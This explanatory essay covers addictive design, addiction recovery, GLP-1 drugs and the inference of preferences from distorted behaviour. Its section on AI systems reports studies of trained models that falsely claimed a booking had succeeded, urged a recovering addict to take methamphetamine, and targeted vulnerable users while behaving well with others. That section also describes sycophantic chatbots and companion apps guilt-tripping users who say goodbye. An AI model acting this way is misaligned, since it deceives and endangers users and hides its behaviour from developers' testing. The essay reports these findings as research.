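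The averages also describe the product as a whole rather than the particular features that may be adversarial. Someone may be glad that Instagram exists because it keeps her in touch with her cousins, and still be worse off because of its endless feed. To test a feature, researchers need to switch it off and leave the rest alone. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues did this in a small experiment with Netflix and found that people watched less when they turned autoplay off. Platforms routinely run such tests on millions of users, but they seldom publish the results and have little reason to measure whether users' lives improved.

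The other reply is that adults know what they like. When Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users in 2018 how much they would need to be paid to give up the site for a month, the median answer was about $100. After a month without it, people still wanted a large payment to stay off for another month, though somewhat less than before. Food companies can likewise argue that people buy crisps because they like them. On this view, calling a seller an adversary expresses disapproval of other people's pleasures.

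This is a fair objection to anyone who infers manipulation from popularity alone. It has less force against the evidence from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, because the users chose their own limits. If someone chooses to scroll at midnight and chooses at breakfast to block the app, respecting his choices doesn't settle which one to respect. The appeal to informed choice is weakest for children, whose cases dominate the courts.

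### Court and regulatory findings on addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict on an individual's claim that social media's design had harmed her. The plaintiff, aged 20, had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (The Hans India) reports that her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. The jury found, by ten votes to two, that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had failed to warn users adequately and that their designs were a substantial factor in her harm.

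The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It added $3 million in punitive damages because it found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health can't be linked to a single app, and YouTube argued that it is a streaming service rather than a social media site. The head of Instagram called extreme use problematic but denied that it was addiction.

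The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, so the verdict is not final. The verdict also concerns one woman's history. The jury did not decide how often the same features harm other people, and other juries may see different evidence.

As of early November 2026, no second jury had ruled on an individual's claim, although *What's the latest in US trials* (The Standard) reports more than 3,300 such lawsuits in California's state courts alone. Two cases due for trial over the summer ended in settlements or withdrawals. A trial of claims by two more teenagers had reached jury selection when Meta and then Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled the remaining claims. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that settling keeps executives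 off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Those documents could have shown what the companies knew about their designs.

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed with nearly every American state to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Juries in New Mexico have also ruled against Meta in two cases, with penalties totaling almost $26 billion, but those cases concerned sexual exploitation and data privacy. Meta says it will appeal both. Newspapers often report these sums together, though only the Los Angeles verdict directly addressed whether addictive design had injured someone.

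European regulators have looked at designs rather than at individual victims. In February 2026 the European Commission said that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations fuel the urge to keep scrolling (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Its preliminary findings were that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time reminders. In July it reached similar preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook.

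In November the Commission turned to the algorithm behind TikTok's feed. According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), it wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users say they want. An official acknowledged that this was aimed at the company's engagement-based business model. The Commission's earlier findings objected to particular ways of increasing viewing time, but now it is objecting to the use of viewing time as a proxy.

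All three findings are preliminary. The companies can still respond, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover only if it confirms its views. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Meta replied that its accounts for teenagers let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports this reply alongside research from two American universities, which found that 66 per cent of Instagram's safety tools for young people either did not work or were too hard to find. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the case against Meta contestable.

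### AI systems as designers

A slot machine's designer has to find one trick that works on many people, but an AI system that talks to its users can use a different trick on each of them, and it can learn these tricks in training. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed how this can happen by training language models to earn approval from simulated users, which were played by another language model. In one setting the model gave something like therapy, and in another it helped to book travel.

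The trained models learned to deceive and manipulate. A booking assistant told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In one therapy example, the model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on ordinary users would probably notice nothing wrong.

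Nobody had told the models to target vulnerable people. Training made responses that won approval more common, and a few users approved of harmful ones. Training the models against this behaviour helped in some cases, but in others they shifted to subtler forms of it. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and a language model told to play a gullible person may be easier to manipulate than any real one. The researchers also trained directly on the users' approval, with fewer safeguards than a large developer would normally apply.

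A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in the trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

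Companies that make companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps in 2025. In about four out of ten, the chatbot answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a mental wellness app, never did so, which shows that a companion app can work without these tactics. The study doesn't establish whether the other companies built these tactics in or the models picked them up in training.

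In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. A user who stays to argue with a chatbot raises the company's engagement figures as much as one who stays because he enjoys it. But users who felt manipulated were more inclined to stop using the app and criticize it to others, so a company that measured only conversation length could drive its customers away.

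Flattery is less likely to provoke that reaction, because people tend to like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first released in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or hurting someone. They then had more than 1,600 people read or take part in conversations about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

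The same people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its model by user satisfaction would see each of those responses as a success. A single conversation can't show what years of such advice would do to a friendship or a marriage, and a worried person sometimes needs reassurance. But participants often described the flattering model as fair and objective, so they had little reason to discount what it told them.

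## How far human motives correct themselves

Writers on failed proxies tend to choose striking cases, such as the rat that starves beside a lever, and rarely record ordinary successes, such as people who stop eating when they are full. A collection of failures therefore can't show whether human motivation is misaligned overall or mostly works and fails in unusual cases. To find out, we need to know what share of people who meet a temptation come to harm, and how long the harm lasts.

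Drugs are a good place to start because they act unusually directly on the brain's reward system and national surveys have counted their users for decades.

### Dependence and recovery

In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large American survey to estimate how many people who try a drug ever become dependent on it. Dependence is a psychiatric diagnosis that requires at least three of seven signs within a year, such as withdrawal symptoms or a failed attempt to stop. Drug Policy Facts, a drug statistics website, quotes the paper's estimates for the first ten years after first use. In *Quitting Drugs* (2013), Heyman used data from the same survey to work out how long dependence lasts.

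| Drug | Users dependent within ten years | Users dependent at some time in life | Time until half of dependent users recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 30 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 16 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 6 years |

For three of the four drugs, most users never become dependent. The figures would be higher for regular users, since they include people who tried a drug only once. Global estimates are similar. According to the review *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, about 296 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021, and 39.5 million of them, or 13 per cent, had a substance use disorder.

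Nicotine is a large exception, and overeating may be another, since about 40 per cent of American adults are obese. "Failure at the edges" fairly describes what cocaine does to the people who try it, but it doesn't fit cigarettes and may not fit food in rich countries.

Heyman counts people as recovered if they were once dependent and have not met the definition for at least a year. In three American surveys carried out between 1990 and 2003, between 76 and 83 per cent of people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had recovered by this standard. A simple curve fits the survey data well:

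share recovered after Y years = A(1 − e^(−rY))

A is the share who eventually recover, and r determines how quickly they do. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17. Of 100 dependent users, about 15 recover in the first year, 13 in the second, and nearly half by the end of the fourth. The curve implies that someone who has been dependent for ten years is as likely to stop in the coming year as someone who has been dependent for two. This is hard to reconcile with Redish's model, in which the drug's learned value rises with every dose, though the survey combines people who took very different amounts.

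Most of these people seem to have recovered without professional help. In the largest survey, at most 16 per cent of currently dependent people were in treatment, even counting support groups and religious counselling. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become dependent on opiates in Vietnam. Among the 94 per cent who had no treatment, fewer than 12 per cent relapsed within a year of coming home. Nearly 70 per cent of those who had treatment relapsed, presumably because the worst cases sought help. The soldiers had also left a place where heroin was cheap and plentiful, which most people who want to stop can't do.

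Critics say these surveys miss the people who never recover, because many of them are dead, in prison or hard to find. Heyman calculates that if the surveys missed one addict for every four they counted, and none of the missed addicts had stopped, the recovery rate would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. For the rate to fall to 20 per cent, which is closer to the common picture of addiction as a lifelong disease, the surveys would have to have missed three addicts for every one they counted, all still addicted. That would mean almost 20 million uncounted addicts in the United States.

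Heyman's defence is convincing about the broad pattern, though "recovered" is a loose term. It includes people who still have two signs of dependence and people who have given up cocaine but become dependent on alcohol. Even four years of dependence can end a career or a marriage.

Recovery also depends on more than the drug. Half of white Americans who became dependent on cocaine had recovered after about three years, while the same share of Black Americans took about eight. The drug acts on the same reward system in both groups, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the rest of their lives, including what they could turn to instead of cocaine.

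### Rats with something else to choose

Laboratory animals readily take cocaine when they have no alternative, as *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* confirms. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats one lever for cocaine and another for saccharin. The rats sampled both levers each day, then chose between them eight times, and they preferred saccharin.

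To make cocaine more attractive, the researchers raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, but the rats still chose the saccharin-sweetened water. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds reduced the preference only slightly. Rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, more than tripling their daily intake, switched to saccharin when given the choice. So did rats that had been taking cocaine for an hour immediately before the choice.

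Company can have the same effect. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro, Zhang and colleagues gave rats a choice between a drug and time with another rat. The rats chose company over heroin and methamphetamine, whatever the dose and however addicted they had seemed by the researchers' measures. Choosing company also prevented the craving for methamphetamine that normally grows in the weeks after a rat stops taking it.

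It is not clear how far these results apply to people. In most earlier studies, monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to food, sometimes while losing a dangerous amount of weight. Lenoir and colleagues point out that most of that food was barely sweet, but in one study every monkey chose the highest dose of cocaine over a sugar pellet. *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine* (Zernig, Kummer and Prast, 2013) notes that people with drug problems often prefer drugs to the company of others.

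Venniro's experiments may help to explain the difference, because the protection weakened when the other rat arrived late or when choosing it brought punishment. Someone who has lied to his friends for two years likewise has to wait to see them and will probably face an unpleasant conversation when he does, whereas his dealer answers at once.

Lenoir and colleagues suspect that very sweet drinks, like the saccharin water in their experiment, are themselves a supernormal stimulus, so their rats may have swapped one failed proxy for another.

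Treatment programmes have tried offering people an alternative reward. In a 1994 trial with 40 cocaine-dependent patients, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave half of them vouchers for each clean urine sample, exchangeable for goods such as sports equipment. These patients stayed off cocaine for an average of nearly 12 consecutive weeks, compared with six for patients who had the same counselling without vouchers. A modest, prompt reward can evidently compete with cocaine in people too.

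### What keeps a drive within bounds

Outside the laboratory, the most common check is satiety. Suppose a man has 12 free hours and four activities he likes, and that S hours of any one do him 6S − S² units of good, the formula used earlier for sugar. Spending all 12 hours on one activity gives him −72, while spending three hours on each gives him 9 per activity, or 36 in total. He can get this right without knowing the formula if he tires of each activity at about the right time, so that the next one attracts him more.

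*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes the brain as pursuing many goals at once and treats this kind of balance as the main defence against proxy failure. The mix of goals also has to keep changing, and people are good at this because they form new goals when old ones are frustrated. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to groups, which solve problems better when members work alone for a while before combining their ideas. If everyone talks constantly, they converge on one approach and share its mistakes.

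The argument is persuasive for drives that fail separately, but less so when one product appeals to several of them. A phone offers gossip, flirtation, games and approval, so a user who tires of one can move to another without putting the phone down. The man with 12 free hours would feel that he was varying his weekend. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also argue mostly from examples and don't say how much diversity is enough.

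People also learn from bad outcomes, provided the outcomes follow quickly. Many East Asians carry a gene variant that lets a toxic product of alcohol build up in the blood, so even one drink can make them flushed and sick. People with two copies of the variant almost never become alcoholics. Drinkers without it may feel good within minutes and not discover the damage to their liver until 20 years later.

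Social custom can outweigh even an immediate penalty. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that people with one copy of the variant made up 2.5 per cent of Japanese alcoholics in 1979 and 13 per cent in 1992. Genes can't have changed that much in 13 years, so the more likely explanation is that drinking had become a bigger part of social and working life. Norms can also discourage a harmful habit. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and fewer than 12 per cent did in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes and smoking bans, though nicotine was as addictive as ever.

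Some people bind themselves in advance, as the users who set limits on their phones did. This can work, but most people who could do it don't. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up, but smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference remained at a surprise test after a year.

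John and colleagues suggest that when a proxy failure persists, the pressures against it are probably weak. Cigarettes are a good example. A smoker rarely feels she has had enough for the day, and the worst harm comes decades late. For most of the twentieth century she could also smoke at work, at dinner and in bed, so smoking rarely kept her from doing other things. A cocaine binge, by contrast, can get someone fired within a month. This may be part of why people recover from cocaine dependence so much sooner than from dependence on cigarettes.

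### Remedies for each variant

Where the checks are too weak, the best remedy depends on how the proxy failed.

Better information can reduce regressional error. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group made considerably more accurate predictions, although most of the women thought the profile would be more useful. A stranger's report is also noisy, but it comes from someone who has had the experience.

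Information helps much less with a smoker, who already knows that smoking kills, or with someone who drinks more than is good for her because the glass is large. A limit is more promising for extremal failures. Eleni Mantzari, Theresa Marteau and colleagues persuaded 21 pubs, bars and restaurants in England to stop selling their largest glass of wine, usually 250 millilitres, for four weeks. Customers could still order as many smaller glasses as they liked, but the amount of wine sold fell by about 8 per cent. But a limit also applies to people whom the larger amount would not have harmed.

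Correcting a causal failure requires a second signal that the same trick can't set off. The gut's response to real sugar is a natural example. An artificial signal could be added to slot machines that play cheerful sounds even when a player wins back less than the stake. In 2015 Mike Dixon and colleagues altered a slot machine simulator to play an unpleasant sound after these outcomes instead. Players then recognized them as losses and remembered fairly accurately how often they had won, whereas with the usual sounds they overestimated their number of wins. Correcting a player's beliefs may not stop him playing, especially if he plays for the trance and doesn't much mind losing.

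A manufacturer has no reason to add the unpleasant sound, so adversarial failures usually require rules for designers. Norway removed all its slot machines in July 2007 and later introduced state-run ones with compulsory limits on losses. Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the removal and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems, with little sign that they had moved to other games. A ban also takes the machines away from people who enjoyed them harmlessly. A rule against disguising losses as wins would take almost nothing away from those players, but designers could look for another trick it didn't cover.

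Real cases often need more than one remedy. A sweet, soft, heavily advertised snack may call for both a smaller packet and a rule about advertising. A better label would help only buyers who didn't know what was in it.

### GLP-1 drugs and weakened drives

All these remedies change what surrounds the drive without changing the drive itself. Newer drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, seem to weaken the drive. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and the best known is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Many patients have reported losing interest in alcohol as well as food.

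Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in 2025. Forty-eight adults with alcohol use disorder, none of them seeking treatment, received weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The semaglutide group then drank less in a laboratory session where participants could drink what they liked. In daily life, they also reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. But they drank on about as many days as the placebo group, and their average intake over all days was not reliably lower.

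That pattern looks more like stronger satiety than a lost taste for alcohol, since people drank as often but stopped sooner. A small study published later in 2025 suggests another possible reason. Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues gave 20 people with obesity the same measured drink. In the ten who were already taking a GLP-1 drug, breath alcohol rose more slowly, and they felt less drunk. If a fast rise in the reward signal helps make a drug addictive, slower delivery might make alcohol less addictive, as it does for nicotine in a patch. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the drug, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

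Larger studies have had mixed results. In a six-month Danish trial with 127 patients, an older GLP-1 drug, exenatide, did no better overall than a placebo. In an exploratory analysis, obese patients drank less on exenatide, while patients of normal weight seemed to drink more. In Swedish health records covering more than 220,000 people with alcohol use disorder, Markku Lähteenvuo and colleagues found that patients were about a third less likely to be hospitalized for the disorder during periods when they took semaglutide. People may start such a drug when they are already trying to look after themselves, which could explain part of the difference.

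Suppose these drugs do reduce drinking. They could do so by repairing the proxy or merely by turning it down. Recall that a product's attraction, M, is its worth to the buyer, G, plus attraction that brings no benefit, X. A repair would shrink X and leave G alone:

before: wine 8 (G = 3, X = 5), evening class 6 (G = 6, X = 0)
after a repair: wine 3, class 6
after halving the pull of wine: wine 4, class 6

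Here both changes send the drinker to her class, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching her. Now suppose the wine comes with a weekly dinner among old friends and is worth the full 8. A repair would leave its pull at 8, but halving would cut it to 4, and she would miss the dinner for a class she values less.

Semaglutide has no access to G, so it could probably make a true repair only by luck. But it seems to be more selective than a drug that dulls every pleasure. In a 2017 experiment, John Blundell and colleagues gave it to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks. They ate about a quarter less than on a placebo, and their preference for fatty, energy-dense foods weakened relative to other foods. In pooled results from four large obesity trials, people on semaglutide were no more likely to develop symptoms of depression than people on a placebo, though those trials excluded people with serious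 psychiatric illness.

When participants in one large trial stopped taking semaglutide, they regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. The drug had evidently suppressed their original appetite rather than retrained it. This suggests that semaglutide is closer to a limit on appetite than to a correction of the hunger signal.

Whether the new preference is better than the old one then depends on who chose it and why. A woman who has tried for years to drink less, and takes semaglutide for that purpose, is imposing a limit on herself, as others do with a savings account. Her weaker craving is closer to what she wanted all along. Hendershot's participants had not sought help with their drinking, and some may have been content with it. For them, drinking less could improve their health without being something they had wanted. A man who takes the drug for diabetes and finds that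 he no longer looks forward to cooking with his brother has lost something that counts of drinks or calories don't measure.

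## Inferring what people want from distorted behaviour

A doctor can ask a patient whether he misses cooking with his brother. A system that recommends videos or products usually has only a record of what each user did. Engineers therefore use preference learning, in which a system observes someone's choices and works backwards to the wants behind them. This requires an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The usual one is that people mostly pick what they value most, but sometimes slip at random:

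probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(α × value of the option)

Slips become rarer as α increases. Suppose a man drinks tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. If α is 1, odds of nine to one mean that tea is worth 2.2 points more to him than coffee, because e^2.2 is about 9. A different α would change the size of the gap, but we would still infer that he prefers tea.

The formula works for choices about tea, where mistakes are equally likely in either direction. But addiction, temptation and advertising each push choices in a particular direction, and the formula counts that push as part of what the person wants.

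### One smoker, three explanations

Consider a woman who smokes every day except one week each January, when she throws her cigarettes away. At the end of the week she buys a packet at a kiosk on her way home from work. She tells her friends she wants to quit.

The simplest explanation is that she likes smoking. She smokes on 358 days a year and abstains for one week in January, so the formula scores smoking 3.9 points higher than abstaining and counts that week as a mistake. Perhaps she talks about quitting because people expect smokers to.

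Another explanation comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They assume that a smoker follows a consistent plan that takes future harm into account. Her enjoyment today depends on a stock of past smoking, S, which builds up as she smokes and fades at a rate δ:

change in S = smoking now − δS

A larger stock of past smoking, S, makes a given amount of smoking less satisfying but also makes her want the next cigarette more. If the addiction is strong, her best plan is to keep smoking heavily when S is just above a tipping point and to stop at once when it is just below. Stopping hurts in the short run, so she may sensibly put it off while she looks for a less painful method, and several methods may fail. On this account, her failed attempts each January were trials of methods that didn't work. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but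 can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't.

A third account, Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), treats the purchase at the kiosk as a mistake. Familiar cues can put an addict into a "hot" mode, in which she smokes whatever her preferences are, because her attention has narrowed to the cigarette. In the "cold" mode she considers everything, including the chance that smoking now will make the hot mode more likely later. They point out that 70 per cent of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. None of the earlier economic theories can explain why some addicts call a dose a mistake even while they are taking it. But in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel describe drug use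 as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue.

| Explanation | What she wants | Why she starts again | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes smoking | To smoke | The week off was a slip, or for show | Leaving her alone |
| Rational addiction | To stop, if stopping were less painful | This way of quitting cost too much | An easier way to quit |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Not to smoke | The kiosk set off a purchase she didn't want | A route home without a kiosk |

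*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) used a national American health survey to compare rational addiction with two rival theories, that smoking isn't addictive and that smokers ignore the future. The estimates favoured rational addiction. But the smoker in Bernheim and Rangel's theory also plans ahead in the cold mode, and they accept that smokers cut down when they expect prices to rise. Evidence of planning therefore can't show whether their theory or rational addiction is right.

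Commitments are more revealing, because a woman who expects to carry out a consistent plan has no need to pay for limits on her future choices. Becker and Murphy's theory therefore has trouble explaining the smokers in the Philippines who risked their savings on a nicotine test, though Becker and Murphy could reply that the savings account was just another method of quitting. The 89 per cent who declined the account fit all three explanations, since some may have been content to smoke and others may have wrongly expected to quit without it.

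Much of the disagreement is about how seriously to take an addict who tells her friends "I want to quit." Becker and Murphy treat this as a remark about drawbacks, while Bernheim and Rangel treat it as evidence that her choices don't match her preferences.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

One might hope that enough observations would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that they wouldn't, even if an observer knew what the woman would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows only the behaviour, π:

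p(R) = π

A person's behaviour depends on her reward function R, which represents what she wants, and her planner, which turns R into actions. Her behaviour alone is not enough to identify either one, just as knowing that two numbers add up to ten is not enough to identify the numbers. Any R is consistent with her behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, a smoker may hate smoking but have a planner that doesn't take that into account.

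Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

- She wants nothing. Her planner ignores R and produces π.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. R gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
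- She is perfectly irrational. R gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she always picks the lowest score.

No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because combining p and R gives π. Each absurd explanation consists of that program and a few extra lines, so its length is close to the minimum.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. In the sensible one, she wants not to smoke, but cues lead her to smoke anyway. Negating both the reward function R and the planner's use of it gives an account in which she wants to smoke and her planner aims at the opposite of what she wants. Both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, and the two minus signs make the second almost no longer as a program.

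Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are errors and how large each error is. That information isn't in π, and people disagree about it. In one experiment, participants disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity might rule out the three absurd explanations, but it still couldn't rule out the reversed one.

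The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as adding a minus sign take little space. That seems fair, since a language built to make one answer short would already contain the answer.

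### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People judge one another's wants every day and often agree, so they must be relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions as well as on simplicity. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For instance, the assumption that people seldom aim at the opposite of what they want rules out the reversed smoker. An observer can't derive this assumption from behaviour alone, so someone has to supply it.

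Armstrong and Mindermann see two problems with using evolution as a neutral source of such assumptions. If selection shaped human planning, researchers could work out which habits of thought served people well in ancestral environments and infer the planner from those. The first problem is that this would be extremely difficult in practice. The second is that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. A system that relied on that assumption might conclude that a couple who use contraception want a baby and keep making the same mistake.

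A different approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have four tens, or she may hope to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he does. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program was using the cards or Bob's confidence, provided its labels meant what they seemed to mean.

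The experiments that separated wanting from liking are a start on interpreting brain responses, whose meaning isn't obvious from the responses alone. If the smoker's brain responded strongly to the sight of the kiosk and weakly to the cigarette, that would favour the account in which cues trigger mistakes, at least for anyone who already thinks that liking is the better guide to what she wants. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* develops a model of this kind for economists and sets out conditions that combine choices with other kinds of data, so researchers who had both could find evidence against the model.

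An observer could instead ask a person what she wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme, however, speech is also behaviour, and a suitable planner could produce any statement, whatever she wants. The observer therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Most of us would accept that assumption, but Becker and Murphy disagree with Bernheim and Rangel about it.

### Models that allow for temptation

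If a system needs assumptions about human error, its designers can at least make them realistic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for someone choosing where to eat in a small grid of streets. Their program allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and for impatience, which it models with the same kind of discount curve used earlier to explain why a gambler abandoned his plan to stay at home.

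An impatient walker can be naive or sophisticated. Alice is naive. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, not foreseeing that a doughnut shop on the way will tempt her, and ends up eating at the shop instead. Beth has similar tastes but expects the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour is useful evidence about her preferences because it takes longer and makes little sense unless she expects to be tempted. We could draw a similar conclusion if the smoker started walking home by a longer street without a kiosk.

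The program scores many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness by how well each predicts the route. In one test, the same walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took a detour to the café once. From these three trips, the program calculated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the detour only as noise.

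Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said that she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it is reasonable to be unsure after three trips. Other participants, who knew nothing about the walker, were asked to explain a single trip. They were more likely to suggest that she had made a factual mistake, or preferred the shop she chose, than that she had given in to temptation.

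The walker was fictional and had no real tastes, so the program's inferences could be tested only by whether human judges agreed with them. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better test is a priority. Their program also can identify only the errors its designers thought of. It would have to attribute a purchase triggered by a cue to impatience, ignorance or chance. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising early attempt to learn the errors from data instead, by starting with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusting it to fit. That starting point is itself a normative assumption, though a mild one.

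Language models might supply the missing assumptions, since they are trained on many stories about people who give in to temptation. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on records of human decisions. When the models predicted how people would choose between gambles, their predictions followed the average payoff more closely than people's actual choices did. When the models inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their answers closely matched those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people act rationally. Newer models may predict choices better. But agreement with human judges is weak evidence that a model has inferred preferences correctly if the judges also overestimate how rationally people act.

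### Engagement as evidence of what users want

Social media companies infer preferences on a far larger scale, mostly from engagement (clicks, replies and time spent). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

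Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective side thinks. The reflective side gets a benefit v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she uses the platform at all, then on average

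length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. If the impulsive side never interferes, she looks at five items and gains 5. Now suppose the platform makes its content more "moreish", which raises p and changes nothing else:

p = 0.5: six items, benefit 4
p = 0.8: nine items, benefit 1
p = 5/6: ten items, benefit 0

If p rises any further, a visit does her more harm than good and she stops coming. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. It could instead have left p at zero and made the content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9. She would again have looked at ten items, but her benefit would have been 10. No one can tell from the length of her sessions which of these changes the platform has made.

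The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and its only mistake is treating time spent as a sign of enjoyment. In a more realistic version, content that appeals to users' impulsive side is also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while and then stop doing so. Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a little other data could help a company tell whether more engagement is still benefiting its users.

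The model's user is better at protecting herself than many real people. She knows how much good an average visit does her and leaves once it does none, whereas someone who misjudges this could keep coming back for years even though the visits do more harm than good. The model also makes the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. Becker and Murphy would dispute this. In their theory, a user who suddenly deletes her account could have been following a consistent plan all along.

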